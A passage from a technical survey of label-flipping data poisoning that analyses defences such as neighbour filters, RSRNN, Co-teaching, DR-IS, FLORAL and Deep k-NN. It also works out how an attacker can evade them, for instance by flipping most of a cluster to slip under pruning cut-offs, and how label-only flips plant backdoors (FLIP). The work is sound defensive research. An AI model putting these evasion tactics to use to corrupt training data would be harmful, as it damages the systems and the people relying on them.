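If the attacker flips 10 per cent of labels at random, the false label wins the vote among a point's nearest neighbours in about one case in 6,800. If the attacker flips 51 per cent of one cluster, the false label wins in 40 per cent of cases, the true label wins in 35 per cent, and the rest are ties.

The next table shows the results of applying the filter once, with a threshold of 0.6 so that ties change nothing. The last column gives the errors caused per flip when a model follows each cluster's majority without the filter.

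| False labels in the cluster | Votes for the false label | Votes for the true label | False labels after filtering | Share of flagged examples really flipped | Errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 30% | 5% | 85% | 8% | 89% | 0 |
| 51% | 40% | 35% | 53% | 48% | 1.96 |
| 60% | 63% | 17% | 75% | 28% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 97% | 0.6% | 99% | 3% | 1.25 |

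The filter removes most of the false labels when they make up less than half of a cluster, but adds more when they make up over half. Suppose an attacker relabels 51 of a cluster of 100 crossed sevens as ones. The filter corrects about 18 of those, but it also turns about 20 of the 49 correctly labelled sevens into ones, which leaves about 53 false labels. Wilson's rule with three neighbours deletes half the cluster and raises the share of false labels from 51 to 52.5 per cent.

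Repeating the pass makes things worse. If we treat the labels as independent before each pass, the share of false labels goes from 51 per cent to 53, 57, 69 and 91, and a fifth pass turns almost the whole cluster false. In practice the labels would not stay independent, because nearby examples share many neighbours, so some patches of the cluster would probably settle on the true label and others on the false one.

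A stricter threshold does not help either. With $\eta=0.8$, at least eight of the ten neighbours must agree. The filter corrects about 93 per cent of flips when 10 per cent of labels are false at random. But in the cluster with 51 per cent false, it corrects about 5 per cent of the flipped labels and corrupts about 6 per cent of the true ones, so flipped labels remain the majority.

The size of the neighbourhood makes more difference. In a large cluster with 60 per cent false labels, raising $k$ from 10 to 50 increases the false label's chance of winning the vote from 63 to 90 per cent, because a larger sample is more likely to match the local majority. But if the cluster has only 20 members, at least 31 of the 50 neighbours lie outside it. If those outsiders are correctly labelled sevens, at most 12 of the 50 votes are false and the filter repairs every flip. If they are ones and the attacker's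 false label is also 1, the filter labels the whole cluster 1.

A defender could therefore choose $k$ to be more than twice the attacker's budget. If all $k$ neighbours were correctly labelled sevens before the attack, the attacker could not flip enough of them to change the majority. Certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers use the same kind of count. However, a large $k$ can make the filter wrongly relabel small groups. Against 100 flips, $k$ would have to be at least 201, so a real group of 80 crossed sevens surrounded by ones would always be outvoted. The filter would relabel all 80 as ones even without an attack.

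In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) extended the same kind of calculation to any number of classes and used it to predict how often nearest-neighbour classifiers go wrong when label errors are spread at random. The predictions closely matched measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They also found that an image network's output for a test image roughly reproduces the mix of labels among nearby training images, so the vote is a useful first approximation for neural networks too.

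They then changed 20 per cent of MNIST's labels. The trained network's accuracy stayed at almost 100 per cent when the changes were scattered at random, but fell to about 80 per cent when whole groups of similar digits were given the same wrong label. They compare the grouped changes to an annotator marking every poodle as a cat. This is direct evidence that concentrated flips hurt a neural network far more than scattered ones. It also shows that Tavallali and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no study had looked at label noise within clusters. But Drory and colleagues relabelled every member of the chosen groups, so they did not test the effect of a bare majority of false labels.

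### What a safer majority costs the attacker

Flipping a whole group also wastes flips. A pure cluster of $n$ examples takes $fn$ flips and, if the model follows the majority, yields $n$ errors. The yield is therefore

$$\frac{n}{fn}=\frac{1}{f}\quad\text{errors per flip, for } f>\tfrac12$$

If flipped labels hold a 51 per cent majority, each flip could cause close to two errors. The ratio falls to 1.25 at 80 per cent and to one at 100 per cent, which agrees with the 20-point fall that Drory and colleagues measured after changing 20 per cent of the labels. On a training set of 10,000, an attacker with 500 flips could cause about 980 errors with 51 per cent majorities but only 625 with 80 per cent majorities.

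Flipping only a bare majority of a cluster's labels is risky if the defender uses a filter. In the cluster of 100, the filter leaves 53 false labels on average, but chance could easily make it 45 or 60, and below 50 the attacker's 51 flips achieve nothing. Flipping 60 per cent removes most of this risk, since the filter then leaves about 75 false labels, and the yield drops only from 1.96 to 1.67. On these assumptions, a neighbour filter reduces the damage a careful attacker does by about 15 per cent. An attacker who flips 80 per cent gives up more damage than necessary to survive the vote.

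The extra flips may still be worthwhile because they help hide the attack. In a pure, unattacked cluster, neighbours always have the same label. When 51 per cent of the labels are false, the filter flags about 38 per cent of the cluster. At 80 per cent, it flags about 20 per cent, and nearly all the flagged points are correctly labelled. If every label is false, neighbours' labels match again and the filter flags nothing inside the cluster. An attacker therefore has to balance yield against how closely neighbouring labels match.

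This gives the defender a clue that relabelling discards. A dense patch of flagged examples is suspicious even when the filter can't tell which labels are false, and a person who looked at a few of the crossed sevens would see at once which ones were. Classes that overlap naturally also produce such patches, so the defender would have some false alarms to check. Paudice and colleagues recognised in 2018 that poisoned points aimed at the same goal would need more advanced techniques, and left those for later work.

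### When tight grouping hides the poison

Clustered poisoned points can also defeat filters that measure distance instead of taking votes on labels. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters that remove unusual training points. Their attacker adds new points, whose features it can choose, instead of flipping labels. One of the filters removes points that are far from their fifth-closest neighbour. The attacker defeats it by placing poisoned points next to one another, so that each has enough close neighbours to pass.

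Against linear classifiers, poison amounting to 3 per cent of the training data raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on a set of spam emails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews, whichever of the filters the defender used. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, all failed against the same defences. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and under certain conditions, copies of two points, one for each class, can match the effect of any more varied set of the same size, so grouping the poison need not weaken it.

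Filters that measured a point's distance from the average of its class were harder to get past. A small amount of poison barely moves that average, so grouping the poisoned points does not help them pass, and the attacker had to search for points within the permitted distance. On the digits 1 and 7, where such filters work especially well, one of the attacks had almost no effect.

The numbers are weak evidence about label flips, because the attacker has different powers, but the comparison of local and class-wide checks is useful. Label flips don't change the distances between examples, so a filter that uses only distances can't detect them. A filter that also compares an example's label with those of its neighbours can detect flips until they form a local majority. A filter that compares an example with its whole class is harder to defeat this way, but it may also reject a real variety of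 the class that lies far from the average.

### When tight grouping gives the poison away

Grouping can also expose an attack. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that blends real images of one class into new images and gives them the label of another. Blends of many images are close to the class average, so the poisoned images are unusually close together. They built four defences based on this closeness.

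| Defence | Flags an example if | Precision and recall, MNIST | Precision and recall, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | its closest neighbours are unusually near | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Near and far votes | the majority label among its closest neighbours changes when their number doubles | 0.55, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.98 |
| Clustering | it belongs to the group of examples nearest the average of the other class | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 |
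| Distance from the average | it is too near the average of the other class | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The first defence removes points that are crowded together, whereas the filter that Koh and colleagues defeated removed isolated points. An attacker who expected both filters could space the poisoned points about as far apart as real examples are. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade their defences to future work.

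The perfect scores are also partly due to the set-up. Each test used only two classes, with a fifth of the data poisoned, and Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave each defence its highest accuracy. A real defender does not know which examples are poisoned, so could not tune a threshold that way. The last two defences in the table also require the defender to know which class the attacker is imitating.

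Label flips would pass the first defence because the examples are real and normally spaced. The near-and-far vote is more promising for clusters. If 40 of 60 crossed sevens have the label 1 and other sevens surround them, the closest 30 neighbours of an example in the middle will mostly have the label 1, while a neighbourhood several times larger will mostly have the label 7. This change in the majority reveals the flipped cluster, which a vote among only the closest 30 would miss. Doubling the number of neighbours might not be enough to change the majority, so a defender would have to try several sizes.

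Even then, the rule would only locate the cluster. It ignores the example's own label, so it would flag honest and flipped sevens alike. It would also miss a cluster that lies apart from the rest of its class. Its low precision came largely from honest examples near the boundary between classes, where the majority also changes with distance. Gulciftci and Gursoy tested it only against Beta Poisoning, so we don't know how well it would find flipped clusters.

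## How can a model exclude flipped samples while it trains?

A model can exclude a suspect example during training by giving it zero weight in the next update. It can reassess the example every round and readmit it if it was excluded too early, whereas a filter that runs before training can't use anything the model learns. This works well when flipped labels are scattered. But when most labels in a cluster are flipped, the correct ones look like mistakes, and the model may exclude them instead unless it has some trusted labels.

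Tavallali and colleagues published one such defence, regularised SRNN (RSRNN), alongside their cluster attack. It adds two penalties to SRNN, the centroid-based classifier that the attacker uses to find clusters.

### What RSRNN minimises

RSRNN gives each centroid a radius $r_j$ as well as a position and a label, and treats any example farther than $r_j$ from its closest centroid as malicious. Tavallali and colleagues minimise

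$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j\;+\;\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K} G(S_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is 0 if example $i$ lies within the radius of its closest centroid and has the same label as that centroid, and 1 otherwise. The set $S_j$ contains the examples whose closest centroid is $j$, and $G$ measures how mixed their labels are. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties.

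An example outside the radius adds one error to the total whatever its label. Without the radius penalty, a larger radius would therefore never make the total worse, and training could make every radius so large that it excluded nothing. With the penalty, excluding a few distant examples gives a lower total than enlarging the radius to include them.

As in a plain SRNN, training starts by giving each centroid the most common label among its examples, but the paper is inconsistent about which examples count. Its formula includes only those inside the radius, while its stated solution includes all of them. For example, if a centroid has three sevens and two ones inside its radius and four more ones outside, the formula gives it the label 7 and the stated solution gives it the label 1.

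The cluster attack flips labels at random within a cluster, so the two versions will usually agree. The difference matters more for the paper's proof that training settles after a finite number of rounds, which requires that no step raises the first two terms of the objective. In this example, the label 7 produces six errors (two inside the radius and four outside) and the label 1 produces seven, so the proof needs the version that counts only examples inside the radius. In either version, the proof concerns the fit to the poisoned labels and does not guarantee that RSRNN finds any flips.

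### Which examples move a centroid

Training next moves the centroids one at a time. For each example, it compares what would happen if this centroid were the closest with what would happen if the example went to the next closest one. Three yes-or-no questions give eight cases:

| Case | Label matches this centroid | Label matches the next closest | Outside the next closest one's radius | Effect on this centroid |
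|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | None |
| 2 | No | No | No | None |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Pushes it away |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Pulls it closer |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Pulls it closer |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pulls it closer |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | None |

In cases 1 to 3, the example counts as an error whichever centroid it is assigned to, and in case 8 the classifier is correct either way, so moving the centroid has no benefit. Only the other centroid would classify the example correctly in case 4, and only this centroid can do so in cases 5 to 7.

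A plain SRNN already ignores examples whose labels do not match, or pushes the centroid away from them. Adding radii changes only cases 3 and 7. Without radii, case 3 would push the centroid away, and case 7 would have no effect.

Suppose an attacker relabels one crossed seven as a 1 in a cluster that is otherwise correct. The example cannot pull the cluster's centroid towards it, because their labels do not match. If the next closest centroid also has the label 7, the flip has no effect on the centroid's position. If the next closest centroid has the label 1 and the example lies within its radius, case 4 applies, and the flipped label pushes the correct centroid away from its own cluster. Scattered flips can therefore do some harm near the boundary between two classes.

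As in the plain SRNN, Tavallali and colleagues find the position by minimising a smoother substitute for the number of errors:

$$c_j(\mu)=\arg\min_{c}\ \sum_{x_i\in S^{+}}\min\big(d(x_i,c),\,r_j\big)\;+\sum_{x_i\in S^{-}}\max\big(0,\ \mu\,d_i-d(x_i,c)\big)$$

$S^{+}$ contains the examples from cases 5 to 7 and $S^{-}$ those from case 4. This is the plain SRNN's formula, except that it has the cap of $r_j$ in the first sum and uses ordinary distances instead of squared ones. As before, $d_i$ is the distance to the closest other centroid, and training tries values of $\mu$ from 0 to 1.

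RSRNN excludes examples "on the fly" through the first sum. An example inside the radius contributes its distance from the centroid, so moving the centroid closer reduces the total. An example outside contributes the constant $r_j$, which does not change when the centroid moves slightly, so its gradient with respect to the centroid is zero and it does not affect the centroid's update. If the centroid later moves close enough or its radius grows enough to include the example, the example affects the update again.

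### Choosing the radius

With the centroids fixed, training chooses each radius by sorting the distances of the centroid's examples and trying each distance as the radius. Suppose a centroid has four examples with matching labels, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 9, and one with a different label at 2.5. The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.2 per unit of distance. Counting an example exactly at the radius as inside, the costs are:

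| Radius | Examples outside | Mismatches inside | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Radius 3 gives the lowest objective value, so RSRNN excludes the example at distance 9 as malicious, though its label matches the centroid's, and keeps the mismatched example at distance 2.5. If the centroid's label is correct, RSRNN has excluded an honest example and kept a flipped one.

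Extending the radius from 3 to 9 saves one error but adds 1.2 in penalties. In general, extending it by a distance $\Delta$ is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $\lambda\Delta$ matching examples. With a second matching example at 9, the model would have kept both.

The radius tests an example's distance, which a label flip does not change. The radius can catch examples with unusual features, such as a badly scanned digit, but a crossed seven with a flipped label looks the same as one with the correct label. In a healthy cluster, the table of eight cases protects the centroid from flips more than the radius does, and most of that table comes from the plain SRNN.

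### When the false label has the majority

Suppose the attacker relabels 31 of 60 crossed sevens as ones, so that their centroid takes the label 1. The 31 flipped examples match this label and pull the centroid towards them, while the 29 correctly labelled examples count as errors. These 29 also push the mislabelled centroid away if the next closest centroid represents ordinary sevens and they lie within that centroid's radius. But the attacker mixed the two groups at random, so the mislabelled centroid cannot move towards one group and away from the other.

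The radius search makes the same mistake, because it now extends the radius to cover the flipped examples. RSRNN cannot determine from the training data that the cluster should have the label 7. Only a clean validation set, whose labels the defender knows to be right, can reverse the result.

RSRNN uses that set in a pruning step, which removes whole clusters. It first measures how mixed each cluster is by its Gini impurity:

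$$G(S_j)=1-\sum_{m}p_m^2$$

where $p_m$ is the share of the cluster's examples with label $m$. A cluster with only one label scores 0, and one split evenly between two labels scores 0.5. Tavallali and colleagues try cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. For each, they remove the clusters above the cut-off along with all their examples, set up a new model on the remaining data, and measure its error on the validation set. They keep the cut-off with the lowest error and finish training on what is left.

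This test can easily detect the cluster attack because the attack flips only just over half of a cluster. A pure cluster with 51 per cent false labels scores 0.4998, almost the highest possible score for two labels. The defender would need a cut-off of 0.45 or lower to remove it. That cut-off would also remove any natural mixture of two classes more even than about 66 to 34, including some clean clusters near class boundaries.

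An attacker who expected pruning could flip more of the labels in each cluster. The impurity falls to 0.32 when 80 per cent of the labels are false. At 89 per cent it is just under 0.2, the lowest cut-off in the paper, so RSRNN would never remove the cluster, even with a clean validation set. Each flip would then cause about 43 per cent fewer errors than with a bare majority, whereas evading a neighbour filter reduces the errors per flip by only about 15 per cent.

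The clean validation set also covers small clusters poorly, and the cluster attack starts with those. With 10,000 training examples and 800 clean ones, a cluster of 100 has about eight clean examples, so giving it a false label adds about one percentage point to the validation error. A cluster of 20 has one or two, too few for the added error to stand out from chance differences between retrained models.

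### How RSRNN performed

Tavallali and colleagues tested RSRNN against their own attack on the same four datasets, flipping 5 or 10 per cent of the training labels. The clean validation set was 8 per cent the size of the training set. They report that RSRNN had a much lower test error than every other model when the attacker used 30 centroids, and an error lower than or equal to that of the best other model when the attacker used 60. Its error was up to 2 to 3 percentage points lower than that of a plain SRNN.

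That is a modest recovery. The paper does not report how much damage the attack did in these tests, but a 5 per cent budget can raise error by up to 10 points against fixed centroids. If the attack came close to that figure, RSRNN undid less than a third of the damage.

The models in the comparison had different amounts of trusted data. The decision trees and AdaBoost trained without the clean set, while the support vector machine used it to choose settings. K-means took its centroids from the features alone and its labels from the clean set, so no flip could affect it. RSRNN's advantage over k-means is therefore the most informative of these results. That advantage may come as much from better centroids as from finding flips, since k-means places its centroids without using labels.

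Tavallali and colleagues used the 800 clean examples to relabel centroids only for k-means, but a defender could do the same for a plain SRNN trained on the poisoned data. With 30 centroids, each would have about 27 clean examples on average, enough to correct most flipped majorities without discarding a cluster. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether RSRNN's radii and pruning improve on relabelling alone.

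The reported share of flips that RSRNN finds varies within the paper. It is up to 80 per cent in the introduction, but up to 70 per cent in the results section and the supplement. The results section also gives a "true positive" ratio of 50 to 60 per cent, and the supplement gives one of 50 per cent. The paper does not define this ratio. If it means precision, about half of the samples RSRNN removes are correctly labelled. In a training set of 10,000 with 500 flips, a recall of 70 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent would mean that RSRNN removed 350 flips and 350 correctly labelled examples. The remaining 9,300 examples would still include 150 flips.

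We would also expect a precision of 50 to 60 per cent if pruning accounted for nearly all the removals. The attacker flips one more than half the examples in each attacked cluster, so removing a whole cluster removes slightly more flipped examples than honest ones. The radius and the pull of individual examples would then contribute little to detection. Separate results for the radius and for pruning would show whether this is the case, but the paper does not report them.

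Removing a whole cluster also removes everything the model could have learned about it. Once the crossed sevens are gone, the classifier assigns a new crossed seven to the closest remaining centroid. This gives the right label if that centroid represents ordinary sevens, but if it represents ones, the attack succeeds even though the cluster was removed.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) compares RSRNN with the paper's own defence and reports much worse results for RSRNN. On the digits 1 and 7, RSRNN's accuracy with correct labels was 62 or 69 per cent, depending on the settings, and fell to about 40 per cent when a quarter of the labels were flipped. On Moon, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the best of four settings reached 69 per cent with correct labels.

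These figures are probably not a fair measure of the method. Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, and a classifier with ten centroids should get nearly all of them right when no label is false. Poor settings or a fault in the reimplementation seem more likely to explain the low scores. Bal and colleagues list the number of centroids and the penalties they tried but do not mention a clean validation set. They also describe RSRNN's results on the digits as "comparable" to those of their own method, which scored 99 per cent on clean labels, so their text and table are inconsistent. Still, the figures provide no independent support for the original results.

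### Dropping examples with high loss

Neural networks have no centroids, so most methods for training them on bad labels use each example's loss on its recorded label instead. *Co-teaching* (2018) explains that networks tend to learn clean and easy patterns in the first passes through the data and memorise individual wrong labels only later. Early in training, an example with a wrong label should therefore have a high loss, so the method can exclude it.

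If 10 per cent of the labels in a cluster are flipped and the network has learned the proportions, a correctly labelled example has a loss of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, and a flipped one has a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30. Dropping the 10 per cent of examples with the highest loss then removes exactly the flipped ones.

*Co-teaching* trains two networks at once, because a single network that chose its own training examples could reinforce its mistakes. In each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and gives them to the other, which trains only on those. In the schedule described in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020), training starts with the whole batch and drops a growing share of it over ten passes, until that share equals the known share of bad labels. The defender therefore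 has to know or guess how many labels are false, and will not be told the attacker's budget.

Knowing the exact budget may not help a defender when most of the labels in a cluster are flipped. Suppose an attacker flips 500 of the 10,000 labels in a training set, so that 51 per cent of the labels in several clusters have the same false value. Those clusters contain about 980 examples, of which 480 are correctly labelled. If the network learns the proportions of the labels in each cluster, the flipped examples have a loss of about 0.67 and the correctly labelled ones about 0.71, while examples elsewhere have a loss near zero. A defender who drops the 500 examples with the highest loss therefore removes all 480 correctly labelled examples and only 20 flipped ones, which leaves only false labels in those clusters.

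A second network trained on the same data would fit the same majority and keep the same samples. Real networks may do better at first, because they can classify a crossed seven partly by its resemblance to ordinary sevens. The false labels would then have the higher loss for a while, and early selection could remove them. The result depends on whether the network learns what the cluster shares with the rest of its class before it learns the cluster's own labels.

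Small classes cause a similar problem even without an attacker. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) ran Co-teaching on photographs of skin lesions with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, in ways that depended on the image. Correctly labelled examples had much lower losses than mislabelled ones in the largest class, but in two smaller classes they had higher losses than most mislabelled examples, so a rule that keeps low-loss examples would discard them first. The benchmark also tested DISC, which has a separate selection rule for each example. DISC chose cleaner data but kept fewer and fewer correct examples from the small classes as training went on, because the network had already begun to fit wrong labels and had become less confident about right ones.

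Selecting a fixed share from each class may not solve this problem, because, as the 2020 medical paper points out, a batch may contain only one or two examples of a rare class. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Co-teaching to separate genuine astronomical detections from false ones. It notes that the standard rule ranks all the examples in a batch together, so when nearly all the wrong labels are in one class, the rule may discard useful examples from the other.

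### Letting hard examples go

Other recent methods change the loss so that training gradually stops fitting labels the network is unlikely to learn. *Planning to Learn* (2026) uses a "horizon" that shrinks as training nears its end, and examples whose labels still have a low probability fall outside it. With 30 per cent of MNIST's labels flipped at random, the probability assigned to the flipped labels kept rising late in ordinary training. The horizon loss cut their final probability to about a third of what ordinary training gave, and its test error was lower at every noise level tested. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025), which cites poisoning as one motivation, derives another family of losses meant to identify wrong labels and then forget them.

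*Planning to Learn* tested its method only on uniformly random flips, which rarely form a majority in any part of the data. The results are good evidence of how the method handles careless annotators, but weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who concentrates flips.

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, used a harder test as well as random flips. They trained a separate network, found the examples with the largest gradients, and flipped the labels of those. Their own method, DR-IS, decides how often training visits each example:

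1. Train three small networks briefly on the poisoned data.
2. In each network, rank all the examples by loss.
3. Measure how much each example's rank varies between the three.
4. Visit examples with stable ranks less often when training the main network.

An example with a wrong label should be hard for all three networks, so its rank should stay near the top. A correctly labelled example near a boundary may be hard for one network and easy for another. Examples that are easy for all three also have stable ranks, so training samples them less often too. To avoid biasing the updates, DR-IS gives rarely sampled examples a larger weight when they appear.

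The next table shows test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs with a quarter of the labels flipped.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on high-gradient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary training, stopped at its best point | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Sampling by gradient size | 86.0 | 10.0 |
| DR-IS | 87.0 | 84.5 |

Ordinary training memorised 94 per cent of the high-gradient flips, while DR-IS memorised only 15 per cent. On clean data, DR-IS lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The early-stopping figures are upper limits, because Horváth and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set. Sampling by gradient size is a standard way to speed up training, but here 83 per cent of its visits were to mislabelled examples, and the resulting model did no better than guessing.

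Horváth and colleagues compared these results with DivideMix, an older method that uses small losses to separate clean labels from suspect ones and then trains on each group differently. It reached 84.8 per cent on the high-gradient flips, about the same as DR-IS, but took 4.8 times as long. Its small-loss selection rule was less useful on its own. When they used it to choose a quarter of the data, only 0.05 per cent of the chosen labels were false, yet the network trained on them reached just 77.4 per cent. A rule based on average ranks chose a quarter with 3.6 per cent false labels and reached 85.9 per cent. The small-loss rule had kept mostly easy examples, which left the network little to learn from near the boundaries. A defender who reports only precision and recall could therefore miss that a selection with fewer false labels can train a less accurate network.

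Attackers choose high-gradient flips deliberately, but these methods are still well suited to excluding them. Such flips keep a high loss under nearly every network, and Horváth and colleagues limit their claims to wrong labels with that property. The wrong labels in a cluster where 51 per cent are false might not have it. Three networks could disagree about the correct label there, which would make the flipped examples look like the informative boundary cases that DR-IS samples most often. This is a guess, because the paper does not test concentrated flips.

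### Checking neighbours during training

A network can also compare labels between neighbours as it trains, using the features it has learned so far instead of the raw inputs. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier methods that judge an example by its neighbours in such a feature space. An example's neighbours can change as the features improve, so an example that looked suspicious at first may later have many neighbours with the same label.

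The main practical drawback of these methods is the extra computation. They usually have to process the whole training set before each pass to decide which examples to keep, whereas small-loss selection needs only the losses in the current batch. They also still rely on a majority vote, so they can fail where most of the labels are flipped. The features may also adapt to the false labels, since the network learns its features from the same data.

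### Training against simulated flips

FLORAL, a method by Bal and colleagues, flips additional labels during training instead of looking for the ones the attacker flipped. It applies adversarial training to labels. Adversarial training normally protects a model against altered inputs by training it on examples altered to fool it.

FLORAL uses a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on a weight for each training example. Examples with large weights have the most influence on where the boundary lies. In each round, FLORAL works as follows:

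1. Rank the training examples by their current weights.
2. Take the highest-ranked examples, up to a chosen limit, and flip the labels of a random selection of them.
3. Adjust all the weights by one gradient step to suit the new labels.
4. Correct the weights so that they still satisfy the machine's constraints, then start the next round.

FLORAL is designed to learn a boundary that does not depend on a few labels. It can also repair some of the damage, because with two classes, flipping a label that the attacker has already flipped restores the true one. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the poisoned labels this way. They prove that its training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium between the model and the simulated attacker, but the proof does not cover the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

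They tested mainly on flips chosen to do harm, unlike the random-noise studies. Some attacks targeted points far from the boundary or examples that strongly influence a trained model. Others came from earlier work, including the alfa attack on support vector machines and Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. "Neighbour relabelling" is the label sanitisation filter from the same work by Paudice and colleagues, followed by a support vector machine.

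| Data and attack | Labels flipped | Plain support vector machine | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, points far from the boundary | 15% | 82.3 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| Moon, points far from the boundary | 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Moon, alfa | 10% | 89.3 | 95.4 | 90.2 |
| Moon, greedy attack | 25% | 82.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Digits 1 and 7, influential examples | 10% | 92.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
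| Digits 1 and 7, influential examples | 25% | 74.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Film reviews, influential examples | 40% | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

FLORAL improved on the plain support vector machine in every row, but its advantage over the neighbour filter depended on the attack. The filter did better against alfa, and the two performed almost equally well against the greedy attack. On clean Moon data, the filter reduced accuracy to 88 per cent, while FLORAL stayed near 97 per cent. Bal and colleagues adjusted the filter's settings to the amount of poison in each dataset, which a real defender would not know.

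With 40 per cent of the labels flipped in the film reviews, a RoBERTa language model fell to 77.2 per cent accuracy, while FLORAL, using features extracted from a RoBERTa model, reached 86.4 per cent. A plain support vector machine on the same features reached 85.8 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the network's final classifier. Adversarial training added 0.6 points.

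None of these tests used the cluster attack. The closest were the flips far from the boundary on Moon, which, like the cluster attack, hit examples deep inside a class. Simulated flips are of limited use when most of a cluster's labels are false. If 51 per cent are false and FLORAL flips a random tenth of the cluster's labels, 50.8 per cent will be false on average. More flips bring the share closer to half, but the false label keeps its majority on average as long as FLORAL flips fewer than half of the labels and flips true and false ones at the same rate. Simulated flips may make the classifier less certain about such a cluster, but they provide no information about which label is right.

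## Does the feature space matter more than the choice of filter?

For filters that compare an example's label with the labels around it, the feature space mostly does matter more than the choice of filter. In the most careful test so far, a neighbour check did little better than guessing on features from a network trained on the flipped labels, but it ranked most flips near the top on features from a network that had never seen those labels. With good features, though, the choice of filter also made a large difference.

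### How training hides flipped labels

A neural network turns an image into features layer by layer, and its last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of those features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the network prefers "cat" to "dog" only if

$$w_{\text{cat}}\cdot\phi(x)>w_{\text{dog}}\cdot\phi(x)$$

Suppose an attacker relabels a photo of a dog as a cat. Training can fit the false label by changing the final layer's weights, but large changes would make the network misclassify real dogs. Training can also change the earlier layers so that $\phi(x)$ moves towards the features of real cats. After enough training, the dog's nearest neighbours are mostly images labelled "cat", so its false label passes a neighbour check. RSRNN avoids this problem because it measures distance in its input features, which the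 labels cannot change.

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed an early neighbour check on learned features. Deep k-NN applies much the same vote as Wilson's editing rule, but finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's last layer before the output. They tested it on attacks that alter images but keep their correct labels. It removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and 0.6 per cent of the clean images in one test, and all 510 poisoned images and 4.3 per cent of the clean images in another.

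They recommend a $k$ between one and two times the class size, so that a tight cluster of poisoned images cannot fill the neighbourhood. But in both tests they first trained the network on clean data. A defender who doubts the labels has no such network, and training one on those labels brings back the problem.

### The attack used in the comparison

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Roughly, it searches for flips that make training on ordinary images follow the same course as training on images that contain the trigger. Unlike the cluster attack, it is not designed to raise the overall error.

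The choice of which labels to flip matters here too. By flipping 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, FLIP made a network classify 99.4 per cent of test images of trucks as deer when the images carried a faint wave pattern. Relabelling 1,000 trucks at random achieved 16.2 per cent.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam used FLIP to compare feature spaces. They flipped 1,500 labels, or 3 per cent, in attacks meant to have trucks classified as deer, dogs as cats, cats as dogs, and cars as trucks. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the flipped labels belonged to images of dogs, and 1,499 were changed to "cat". About 28 per cent of the dogs therefore had a false label, and about 23 per cent of the images labelled "cat" were not cats.

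### One check, three sets of features

Dey and Islam gave each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j\neq\tilde y_i]$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours and $\tilde y$ is the recorded label. They measured how well the scores separated flipped from correct labels by the AUROC, the area under a standard curve of detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flipped example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, counting a tie as half:

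$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr[d_{\text{flipped}}>d_{\text{correct}}]+\tfrac12\Pr[d_{\text{flipped}}=d_{\text{correct}}]$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the dog-to-cat attack, the check scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the flipped labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, which the researchers did not train further.

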